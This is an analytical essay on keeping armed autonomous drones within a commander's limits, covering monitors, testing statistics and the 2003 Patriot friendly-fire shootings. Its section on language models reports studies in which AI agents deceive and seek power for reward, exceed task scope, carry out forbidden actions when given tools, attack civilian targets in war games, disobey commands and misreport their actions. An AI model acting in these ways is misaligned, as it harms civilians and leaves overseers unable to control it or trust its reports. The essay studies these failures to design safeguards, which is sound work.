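A substitute is stricter only if the original term would also permit everything that the substitute permits. One can test this by looking for an attack that the substitute permits and the original forbids. "Do not attack anyone with raised hands" fails, because a soldier may surrender by waving a shirt, and an unconscious soldier can't raise his hands. "Do not attack anyone on foot" is much safer, though it also spares soldiers walking to the front with rifles.

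Proportionality is the hardest of the three to replace. As Devitt explains, the law makes it the commander's own assessment, although courts compare it with what a "reasonable military commander" would have done. No number stored in a drone can be that assessment. The 200 m rule avoids the need for one by forbidding some strikes that the law might allow, such as one on a rocket launcher with a single farmer nearby. But the rule is stricter than the law only when the drone can see the civilians. A camera can't see a family in a cellar, so the staff mark inhabited buildings on the drones' map before launch.

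A person can make a judgement for the drones only while the link works, so the road mission uses substitutes for that judgement after the link fails. It doesn't allow hostile intent as a reason to fire at any stage. Soldiers need permission to fire first because their lives are at stake, but a drone that comes under fire can leave. If the same commander wanted to find fighters without uniforms in a busy village, the substitutes would permit almost no shots, and she should either keep the choice of target with people or not send the drones.

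### Keeping to the order and missing its purpose

Suppose four drones each hit a lorry and obey every line of their order, but the lorries were carrying tents. Meanwhile, the enemy has got 400 shells to its guns along the same road in two milk tankers, which don't match the target profile.

Detailed orders can also fail when people carry them out. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where the British used a detailed, phased plan instead of mission orders and came close to disaster. Soldiers can abandon a plan that isn't working, but the drones will keep following theirs until it expires.

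The commander can express a little more of her purpose in how targets are ranked. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the Swedish start-up's drone software, which uses a weighted formula to score everything the drone has detected and selects the highest-scoring object as the target. On the road mission, a formula could favour the first lorry of a column when it reaches a narrow causeway, where its wreck would block the others.

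But the drone has to apply the conditions before it ranks the targets. Suppose the score is 0.6 times a vehicle's military value plus 0.4 times the match. A possible launcher with a value of 1 and a match of 0.5 scores 0.80, while a lorry with a value of 0.5 and a match of 0.95 scores 0.68. If the drone ranked them first, it would choose the possible launcher, which may be the timber lorry with its long load. If it applies the match threshold of 0.90 first, it excludes the possible launcher from the ranking.

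Another approach is to give the machine its purpose in words. TechSpot describes a demonstration in California in which the start-up Scout AI entered a command phrase into its system. A large AI model planned the mission and delegated parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and drones. The smaller models issued commands of their own, and a drone destroyed the target. A phrase might convey the commander's purpose better than nine lines of limits. But it is a poor basis for checking a shot, because it gives no figure to check a lorry's distance against. The phrase and the limits can work together if the models plan freely and every shot still has to meet the written conditions.

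### Devitt's advance control directives

Devitt proposes a formal document, the advance control directive, in which a commander decides before losing contact with an autonomous system what it may do while nobody can intervene. She named it after the advance care directives in which patients refuse treatment they don't want.

Most of the work happens before anyone signs the directive. The commander meets lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience, and they simulate the mission many times. They slow down simulations of fast systems, such as defences against cyberattack, so that people can think through each decision, and speed up simulations of slow ones, such as a submarine drone on a long patrol, so that people keep paying attention. The team uses these runs to set the triggers and permitted actions, and checks that the system has received and correctly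 interpreted them. During the mission, the system compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, carries out the matching action and keeps a record, which it sends when contact returns. The planners use the record to improve the next directive.

Devitt suggests that orders cover nine things: a description of the system, the conditions it can operate in, the permitted missions, legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment, and record-keeping. The order for the road mission covers the permitted mission in some detail but lacks most of the others. For example, it doesn't specify who is responsible for the line-of-sight check if the manufacturer wrote it and the commander's staff changed its settings.

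The directive must also cover what the system will not do. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded boat full of Australian citizens. If the order listed only permitted attacks, the vessel would stay hidden by default, and the commander would be responsible for its failure to help.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent offers mixed support. There is considerable evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and few conversations cover the situation that arises. She replies that people can restrict a machine to the functions they can plan for, and that the machine will keep to what was agreed. That is a fair reply for a torpedo sent against one ship in open water. On a public road, the main danger is that events will depart from the plan, and keeping to the agreement does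 not reduce that danger.

The two cases also differ morally, because a patient takes risks with her own body, while the commander's directive puts other people at risk. Devitt responds to a related objection, that commanders risk less than patients do, by noting that commanders face legal responsibility and may suffer lasting moral injury. But the passengers on the bus never agreed to the risk, so although the commander's signature can usefully establish who answers for their deaths, it can't make the risk acceptable to them.

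Devitt holds that a commander can't bear full moral responsibility if somebody misled her or withheld relevant facts. If her staff report good test results but leave out the trials in fog, they should bear much of the blame. Because a commander could use this principle as a reason to ask fewer questions, the directive should record what she asked and what her staff told her. It should also be specific to the mission. Devitt expects armies to build up libraries of directives, which would save work, but tired staff could easily copy outdated details, such as the road used last month, into a new order.

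### Arkin's governor, step by step

Directives leave open how the drone applies its limits at the moment of firing. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, put a checking module between the part of the robot that plans an attack and the part that carries it out. If ρ is the proposed attack and P the set of permissible ones, the governor g works as follows:

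g(ρ) = ρ if ρ is in P; otherwise g(ρ) = ∅

The symbol ∅ stands for the null response, which means that the robot doesn't attack.

Suppose a drone proposes to fire at a lorry with a bus 120 m behind it. The governor compares the proposal with each constraint, finds that the bus is too close, and replaces the attack with the null response. It notifies the planning software, which can look for another position or moment, and tells the operator which constraint was at stake. Arkin told Robohub that much of this work used first-order predicate logic, a notation for stating rules about objects and their relations. The rule about buses would be

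∀b (Bus(b) → distance(b, target) ≥ 200 m),

or "every bus is at least 200 m from the target". He said that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". That is true of the rule about buses. For proportionality, the logic can only apply a number that somebody has already chosen.

The loop back to the planner gives the drone repeated chances to approve an attack by mistake. Suppose the drone has a 1% chance of missing the bus each time it looks. If the planner resubmits the attack 50 times and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one proposal gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. Successive camera frames tend to share their errors, so the true figure should be lower, but a drone can take 50 frames in under two seconds. Rule 2 of the road mission therefore requires the conditions to hold for three seconds, so that a single frame that misses the bus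 isn't enough to permit an attack.

According to the abstract in FoAM's *robot ethics*, Arkin's wider design also includes basic behaviours that incorporate ethical constraints from the outset, an "affective" function that adapts the robot's behaviour after an unethical act, and a part that advises operators of their responsibility for deploying the robot. A commander could write a simple version of the affective function into her order by specifying that a drone loses permission to fire again if it detects a civilian casualty after its own shot.

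The governor's advice is useless to an operator who has lost contact, which is when the road mission needs it most. It is also unclear whether any armed force has adopted the design. When asked whether the Pentagon intended to use it, Arkin told the science writer Hyman, "You have to ask them."

### A Swedish drone that picked its own target

A January 2026 test in Sweden shows how a short written grant works. A drone searched an area, chose a vehicle and dropped an explosive on it, using software from Scaleout and a low-cost munition from the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that people set the parameters, which specified an attack on an armoured engineering vehicle, and that manual input was optional after someone pressed a button to start the system. A pilot stood ready to take over. The drone also relied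 on a "human-drawn map", according to the headline of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026).

The software controlled everything between the start and the explosion. The drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance, detected and located several possible targets, ranked the engineering vehicle highest and flew to it. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no communication. Under the Pentagon's definitions, this was autonomous target selection because people had named a type of vehicle, not a particular one.

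The result is good evidence that a small onboard computer can carry out such an order in snow, but much weaker evidence that it will keep to the order's limits. The top-ranked vehicle was the type people had told the drone to attack, which is the least one would expect. Scaleout gives no false-alarm rate and describes no trial with the right vehicle outside the permitted area or a civilian vehicle inside it. A weapon that ignored its map could have passed the same test if the target was inside the permitted area.

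Scaleout's February post describes a demonstration at Karlskoga that Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. Estimates of a target's position from single frames were off by 0.5% to 5%, and averaging over many frames reduced the error to 1 or 2 m. If the percentages refer to distance, an estimate from a single frame at 1 km could be off by 50 m, which is why line 1 of the road mission has a margin of 50 m inside each edge.

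### Four attacks shared among six drones

A limit on a group of drones is harder to keep than a limit on a single drone. While the link works, a person can keep count for the group. At a demonstration in Florida by the drone-software company Auterion, one operator authorised attacks on three targets, while the software handled navigation and kept the drones out of each other's way, according to the company's account in Defense and Munitions. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that Ukrainian squads leave more to their drones, which decide among themselves which attacks first and when. To do this, the drones need some way of sharing information.

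On the road mission, the commander allows the six drones a total of four attacks after they lose contact. If she sets each drone's limit at four and each carries two missiles, together they could fire all twelve without any drone exceeding its limit.

Sharing a count whenever the radio works doesn't solve this. Scaleout describes a shared record of detections that drones store and pass on when a link is available, so that their copies eventually agree. That is good enough for a map of sightings but not for a count of attacks, because two drones that are out of contact may both have a record showing three attacks, and both carry out the fourth.

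Only quotas fixed beforehand keep the total at four. If qᵢ is the quota of drone i, the commander needs

q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ + q₆ ≤ 4,

and line 6 meets this with one shot each for four drones and none for the other two. Some of those shots will probably go unused. Suppose each armed drone has a 70% chance of finding a lorry that meets every condition, independently of the others. They will make 2.8 attacks on average, and the chance that they make all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Arming all six with one shot each would raise the average to 4.2, but they would then exceed four attacks in 42% of missions.

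The operator can move a quota while the link still works by cancelling it on one drone before giving it to another. If drone 5 has a better view than drone 2, she cancels drone 2's shot, waits for drone 2 to confirm, and then gives the shot to drone 5. If the link fails between the two steps, neither drone has the shot and the group can make only three attacks. If she gave drone 5 the shot first, a link failure could leave both drones with permission.

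Drones out of contact may also attack the same lorry twice, so line 1 gives each drone its own stretch of road. Keeping a drone inside its stretch is a separate technical problem. Saab's *BlueBear successfully demonstrates autonomous containment technology for the RAF* describes 18 months of work on containing drones and keeping drones in a swarm apart.

If drone 1 hits a bus, its own permission can end at once, but that information doesn't reach drones 2, 3 and 4, which may make the same mistake because they run the same software. While the link works, the operator could stop the others after the first error. For the minutes when the link is down, the commander has to decide before launch whether she could accept four wrong strikes from one cause, and lower the quotas if she could not.

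## Making the limits hold, and testing that they do

The order for the road mission has no effect until something on board each drone enforces it. Engineers can write some checks by hand, such as comparing the clock with 14:40. But the steering program learned its behaviour in a simulator, so they can't write line 1 of the order directly into it.

### Why a trained program may cross a line

Training by trial and error makes a program more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In this process a limit is only a deduction from the score, so a big enough gain can outweigh it. In the earlier example, the program gained ten points for stopping a lorry and lost two for crossing the edge of the area. The obvious fix is to raise the deduction to 200.

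That helps only if the simulator records the crossings. If it logs each drone's position once a minute, it will catch a two-second crossing one time in 30. A drone that briefly crosses the line to fire then loses 200/30 = 6.7 points on average and still earns ten, so training would favour short crossings over staying inside. A deduction of 10,000 would end that, but the program might then learn to keep to the middle of the area and miss the lorries near the edges. No deduction can ensure that the program behaves well in situations the simulator never produced, such as a boundary that bends round a village.

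For the MACHIAVELLI benchmark of 2023, Pan and colleagues put agents into 134 text adventure games. Some of the agents were trained by trial and error, and others were built on the language model GPT-4. According to the summary in *PAVE* (2026), the agents deceived, harmed and sought power whenever that increased their reward. This shows that an agent can do well on the measure its trainers chose while doing things they would have forbidden. Text adventures often reward villainy, so we can't use the result to estimate how often a drone would misbehave.

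In the 2026 tests described earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute found that some general-purpose AI agents exceeded the intended scope of their tasks. This doesn't show that the six drones would do the same, because their software can only steer, classify vehicles and request a shot. A general-purpose agent can search for information, write programs and use tools, which gives it many unanticipated routes to a goal. According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), agents built on language models can also decide when to seek human input, so even a rule to ask first depends on the model's judgement. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that such agents weaken the assumptions behind established testing methods, but their analysis excludes narrow rule-based systems and classical machine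 learning. The drones do share one weakness with these agents, which is that a limit may not hold if it exists only as an instruction or a deduction from the score, so a limit that must hold has to sit outside the learned program, where no score can outweigh it.

### A simple program that can overrule a complicated one

Engineers usually enforce such limits with run-time assurance. A complicated program proposes an action, a monitor checks it against the limits, and a simple backup takes over if the action would break one. Many fighter jets have a version of this for human pilots. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

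The backup for a shot is easy because the drone can hold its fire. The steering program sends a request to fire, and the monitor closes the firing circuit only if every condition in the order is met, much as Arkin's governor would.

Keeping the drone itself inside the area is harder, because it can't stop in mid-air. Suppose it flies north at 30 m/s and its backup is a turn at a bank angle of 45°. The radius of the turn is

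r = v² / (g · tan β) = 30² / (9.8 × 1) = 92 m,

where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and β the bank angle. A monitor that waited until the drone reached the edge would let it overshoot by 92 m. A quarter turn also takes 4.8 seconds, during which a 10 m/s wind from the south carries the drone another 48 m. The backup therefore has to start at least 140 m before the edge.

In general, the monitor has to keep predicting what would happen if the backup took over immediately. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express this as

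h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), min h(φ(θ, x)) over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T }.

Here x is the aircraft's present state, and φ(θ, x) is the state it would reach after flying the backup for θ seconds. The function h is the margin to the limit, in this case the distance to the edge. The function h_b is at least zero if, after T seconds, the aircraft is in a state where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely, such as circling well inside the area. At 200 m from the edge, the smallest margin during the turn would be 200 − 140 = 60 m, so the steering program may carry on, provided the turn also ends in such a state. At 140 m the margin is zero and the backup has to take over. At 120 m the margin is −20 m, so even a perfect monitor can't keep the drone inside.

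Some monitors switch over completely to the backup, which can throw away a useful manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues blend the two instead. In its simplest form, the blended command is

u = (1 − λ) · u₁ + λ · u₂,

where u₁ is the pilot's or program's command and u₂ the backup's. Far from any limit, λ is 0 and the monitor changes nothing. As the margin shrinks, λ rises towards 1. Blending suits steering, but the permission to fire has to be a switch, because a drone can't release half a missile.

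The researchers tested the system on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. In fourteen scenarios over five flights, the system had to keep the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and area, separately and in combination. It succeeded every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. They believe this was the first use of this kind of control on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft.

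The tests are strong evidence that a monitor can restrain a fast jet flown by a human pilot, but a learned controller, such as a neural network, might produce combinations of commands that no pilot would think of. The evidence on learned controllers comes from easier settings. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network, with a monitor that its designers had to tune to prevent breaches. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew small drones using neural networks that had learned by trial and error to inspect a spacecraft, while a monitor enforced limits on position and speed.

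Testing a monitor also requires something that tries to get past it. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes language models commanding drones through a server that blocks flights across a boundary. In 49 trials of one mission, the model refused the dangerous flight in words, so the server had nothing to block. Counting these refusals as passes raises the total from 865 to 914 of 1,037 trials across all missions. That is reasonable for judging whether the whole system was safe, but the refusals provide no evidence about the barrier. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a planned flight test of a neural-network wingman that would avoid this problem by using a scripted controller for specific tests of the monitor, with a human safety pilot on board in case the monitor failed.

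### What the monitor can't catch

A monitor can be no more reliable than the readings it receives. It works well when the steering program proposes a forbidden shot, but much less well when both programs rely on the same false information.

| Limit | What the monitor reads | What could mislead it | Possible independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shots | A counter | A missile that fails to leave its rail | A weight sensor on the rail |
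| Time | The drone's clock | A clock fault | A second clock |
| Area | Satellite navigation | False signals from a transmitter | Motion sensors that need no outside signal |
| Distance to civilians | Objects the camera detects | A bus hidden by trees | A radar |
| Identity of the target | The classifier's label | A timber lorry that looks like a launcher | A person, or a sensor that measures a different property |

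The first three limits concern simple quantities, each of which can be measured with a cheap second instrument. Without a second source of position, the monitor would use the same false position as the steering program and approve the spoofed drone's shot 2 km beyond the eastern edge. With its own motion sensors, it could detect that the satellite position no longer matched the distance flown and block the shot.

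Identity has no such simple reading. Suppose the classifier labels one civilian lorry in 100 as military. If the monitor reads that label, it will block none of those mistakes. If it has its own sensor and program, also wrong one time in 100 and for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong about the same lorry only once in 10,000. But suppose both use the same camera, and half of the classifier's mistakes come from the picture itself, because of glare or a tarpaulin, so that any program would make them. The chance that both are wrong is then

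1/100 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) ≈ 1/200.

The second program has halved the errors, whereas an independent one would have cut them by a factor of 100. Glare would not affect a radar, but the radar might still register the timber lorry's long load as a launcher because the two have a similar shape.

The commander can therefore rely on the monitor to limit a mistake to the area, the 40 minutes and one shot per drone, but not to prevent it. For that she needs evidence about the classifier, which has to come from tests.

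### What the Pentagon requires of testers

The Department of Defense's directive requires testing that shows a weapon works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their behaviour in response to it. A test for the road mission would need buses and farm traffic as well as army lorries, and a team playing the enemy that is allowed to jam the link and put out decoys. The team should also see the first day's results before planning the second, because a weapon that finds every lorry on the first day may do badly once the team puts timber on the lorries' roofs.

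Testers also have to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behaviour that nobody programmed and that appears when parts interact. For example, if drivers learn to avoid roads where drones circle, four drones that each obey their orders might together push traffic, including lorries, onto a lane beside a school. Testers would not discover this by flying one drone over an empty range.

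After the main operational test, any further change to the system must go through testing to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features and to identify any new operating states. An operating state describes the system's status. The road mission's drones might have four: searching with a link, searching without one, attacking, and flying home. A state transition matrix records how the system can move between states. Four states allow 4 × 3 = 12 possible moves, and the software must block some of them, such as going from flying home to attacking after 14:40.

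Suppose an update adds a fifth state, in which a drone glides to save its battery. There are now 5 × 4 = 20 possible moves between states, and eight of them are new. A drone searching without a link might switch to gliding and back, restarting its 15-minute limit. Under the directive, testers may have to examine the new state separately, and changes to the matrix may require another operational test of the whole system.

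Because the wording is "may", the director of operational testing decides how much of this to require. The directive also requires "sufficient confidence" without specifying how much evidence is enough, so two programmes could meet it with very different amounts.

Retesting depends on somebody noticing a change. A version number helps for a drone with fixed software, but Richard and colleagues point out that an AI agent with a memory can behave differently next week without any declared change, so the tests go out of date while the records show an unchanged system. Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. If the enemy buys a new model of lorry, for example, the classifier's old error rates may no longer apply. The directive requires monitoring for changes in the environment that call for new tests.

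### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose testers show the classifier civilian vehicles, one per trial, and it never labels one as military. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, a run of 3,000 trials would still be free of errors about one time in 20.

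| Clean trials | Error rate they can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows use the exact equation because 3/n is a poor approximation when n is very small. One success, like the Swedish drone's strike on the engineering vehicle, rules out almost no failure rate. If the X-62A scenarios had been random trials, fourteen successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 19%. The scenarios were not random, but the case for that monitor also rests partly on mathematical analysis, which is possible because the program is simple.

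If one error occurs, testers need about 4,700 trials to establish the same bound. They may fix the fault and start again with the new software, but they can't dismiss the error as a fluke and count only the error-free trials.

The trials also have to include cases the classifier could get wrong in this way. Three thousand pictures of army lorries would provide no information about false alarms. Even a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 civilian vehicles may be too high on a busy road. On an ordinary day about 20 civilian vehicles pass during the mission, which gives one false alarm in 50 missions. On market day 290 pass, which gives one about every third or fourth mission.

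Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the testers run 100 trials a day for 30 days. Trials on the same day share the same light, the same road and perhaps the same borrowed tractors. A standard correction gives the equivalent number of independent trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ),

where m is the number of trials per day and ρ the correlation between trials on the same day. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth 3,000 / 10.9 = 275, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Richard and colleagues warn of a related problem with AI agents, in which each step feeds into the next, so that errors cluster and the usual calculation understates the uncertainty.

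The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If 60 of the 3,000 trials took place in heavy rain, the bound for heavy rain is 5%. An enemy who learns that rain confuses the classifier will wait for rain, so an average over all weather isn't good enough for a weapon, though it may be for a car, whose drivers aren't trying to make it fail.

Testers can run thousands of simulated trials overnight, and the directive encourages using simulation for retesting. But 3,000 simulated trials without an error put an upper bound only on the error rate in the simulator, so testers still need live trials to check that the simulated buses match real ones as the camera records them.

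These numbers create a conflict within the directive. It requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which is sensible when the enemy keeps changing its decoys. But retraining a classifier can alter its errors on any vehicle, so strictly the count of clean trials restarts at zero. If the manufacturer retrains it every two weeks and the range can run 100 live trials a day, each version will get at most 1,400 trials, too few to rule out an error rate of 0.2%. Engineers can partly make up for the missing trials by running each new version on stored pictures from earlier tests. They can also leave the monitor unchanged, so that the evidence for the limits on area, time and shots remains valid after every update to the classifier.

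### Whether language models keep to the rules

Some weapon makers already use language models, though the drones on the road mission don't. In the Californian demonstration described earlier, a large AI model planned an attack that a drone carried out. Several experiments since 2025 have tested whether such models follow the law of war and the orders they receive.

The easiest thing to test is whether a model can identify what the rules require. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. One question concerned a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer was that the strike may go ahead only if the harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage and the attacker takes feasible precautions. Average scores ranged from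 81% to 95%. Language models drafted the questions, though people checked them. Also, a model that picks the right answer from three options may not act on it.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measured that difference outside the military. Llama 3.1 70B never recommended breaking the rules when it could only write text. When it had tools that could carry out transfers, it attempted or completed forbidden ones in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 85% of ambiguous ones. The paper tested one older model, but the gap is large enough that a good score on a written test should count for little when a commander decides whether to let a model control anything.

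Simulated wars come closer to testing how a model behaves. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had six copies of a model play rival nations for 14 turns. Each copy chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30, five of which were attacks on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. He ran the simulation 30 times for each of three models. Depending on the model, between 5 and 20 of the 30 runs included at least one such attack.

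| Model | Attacks on civilian targets per run |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 |

Only the difference between the first and last models was statistically significant. Six nations can make up to 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 choices in a run, so even LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilians in only about 1.4% of them. That is still far too many, because each attack would be a war crime. But it is odd to give a weapon a menu of targets that includes "refugee camp", and a monitor could remove that option. Drinkall doesn't claim that his results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

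In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945. In the legal part of the test, they scored each model on how often it avoided breaking the law when it had the chance. The best commercial models mostly complied, while models small enough to run on equipment in the field recommended illegal actions in close to 70% of cases. Compressing models to fit such equipment also made them perform much worse. These results are worrying for drones, which can't carry the hardware that large models need or rely on a link to it. However, the scenarios are deliberately hard, with human shields and protected sites, so the share of violations in ordinary situations should be lower. The models also gave only written advice, and the study didn't test whether they would keep to an explicit limit while controlling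 a weapon.

*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how models respond to orders from superiors. In 14,400 simulations with 12 models, using scenarios designed to set an agent's goals against each other, agents could take catastrophic actions in violation of instructions and commands. Stronger reasoning often increased the danger. In a separate experiment, however, Li and colleagues found that making a model write out its reasoning was a highly effective safeguard against inadvertent violations. Both findings may be right, because reasoning can remind a model of a rule it would otherwise have overlooked, but it can also produce an argument for breaking a rule when the goal seems important enough. Neither experiment can show which effect would be larger under a particular commander's order.

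Changing the design of a test can also reverse its results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave eight leading models expert-written scenarios and found that they nearly always avoided using nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, models played out nuclear crises against each other and used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost every game, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). A model answering a question about a crisis may behave differently from one that has been losing a simulated war for several turns. The benchmark also found that answers often changed between runs of the same scenario, so a single run in which a model avoids nuclear weapons is weak evidence that it will do so again.

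A better experiment for the commander's purposes would give a model written limits on area, time window and number of shots, place tempting targets just outside those limits, and repeat the trial thousands of times. Testers should score the drones' recorded positions rather than the model's own account, as the drone-command trials already do. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of coding agents, supports this choice because it found unsafe actions accompanied by misleading reports. Testers should also run the full set of trials both without the monitor, to measure how often the model proposes a forbidden shot, and with it, to measure how many such shots get past the monitor.

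## Cases in which weapons hit what nobody meant them to hit

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and its software does much of the detection and classification of targets. British and American investigators examined the shootings, so there is more evidence about them than about most accidents with automated weapons.

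### A British Tornado taken for a missile

According to the Defense Science Board, the batteries were in the region to stop ballistic missiles and were not assigned to defend against aircraft. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet, killing both people on board. The Patriot battery's radar screen had shown the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards the battery's crew, who had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic identification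 query, received no answer and fired.

The mistake began with the software's criteria for identifying missiles. Patriot recognises a hostile missile by its flight profile and other features, including its failure to answer a query. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land happened to meet them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

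Identification equipment failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The battery would not have fired if the Tornado had answered its encrypted query, known as Mode 4. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's equipment before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but there is no firm evidence that the equipment answered any query during the mission. The board thought the most likely cause was a kind of power failure that may not show up in the cockpit. The battery could also have used Mode 1, an unencrypted code common to all coalition aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure would presumably have disabled both modes.

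The board also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a factor, meaning that the crew was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon was working without a crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with a fuller picture of the airspace. The crew kept its full permission to fire in self-defence despite the poor link, whereas on the road mission the commander narrows the drones' permissions when the link fails.

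The crew had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the software would probably have reclassified it. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them, and they could not have known that the extra seconds would help.

The RAF board named eight contributory factors. A separate American investigation put more weight on the Tornado's failed transponder, the device that answers identification queries. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American investigation found the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

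Both investigations found that the shot was within the discretion granted. The crew misidentified the aircraft and applied a rule to it that was correct for incoming missiles. Unlike in the drone's attack on the timber lorry, the target profile was also too wide, and tighter criteria might well have saved the Tornado.

### An order to get ready

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by trying to get a second look before each launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this went wrong. Hawley is a US Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with air defence systems, and the Army asked his laboratory to study the human factors behind the shootings.

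Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, or in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Confidence grew after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles.

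After the Tornado was shot down, crews kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could still classify a target as hostile, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 near Karbala on his way back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference affecting its radars. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found White's aircraft instead.

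US Central Command's summary of its investigation gives a different version, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the F/A-18 for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

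The accounts disagree on whether the false track came from the aircraft or from interference, and on whether anyone ordered a launch. Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had been with the battalion earlier in the war, supports Hawley on the second point in *Blue On Blue* (2004). He wrote that the order to ready the launchers "cocked the gun" for an automated launch. His unnamed sources told him that the missiles left before the crew could check whether the target was flying as fast as a missile. They also said that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so nobody may ever know which version is right.

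In either version, the batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. They used the same kind of radar and software, so their errors could have the same cause, as could those of Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners.

Riggs had seen warning signs in Kuwait before the invasion, when false missiles appeared on the battalion's screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, which made the system, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down an F/A-18. A unit in Jordan had had the same problem, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the units in Kuwait. Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement while he was there.

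His sources also said that the radar of another battery, about 100 miles to the south, showed the other F/A-18 in White's pair as a missile. The officers there received an order to launch, but they were further from the jet and had more time, so they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. If the story is true, a few extra seconds saved the pilot from the same software error.

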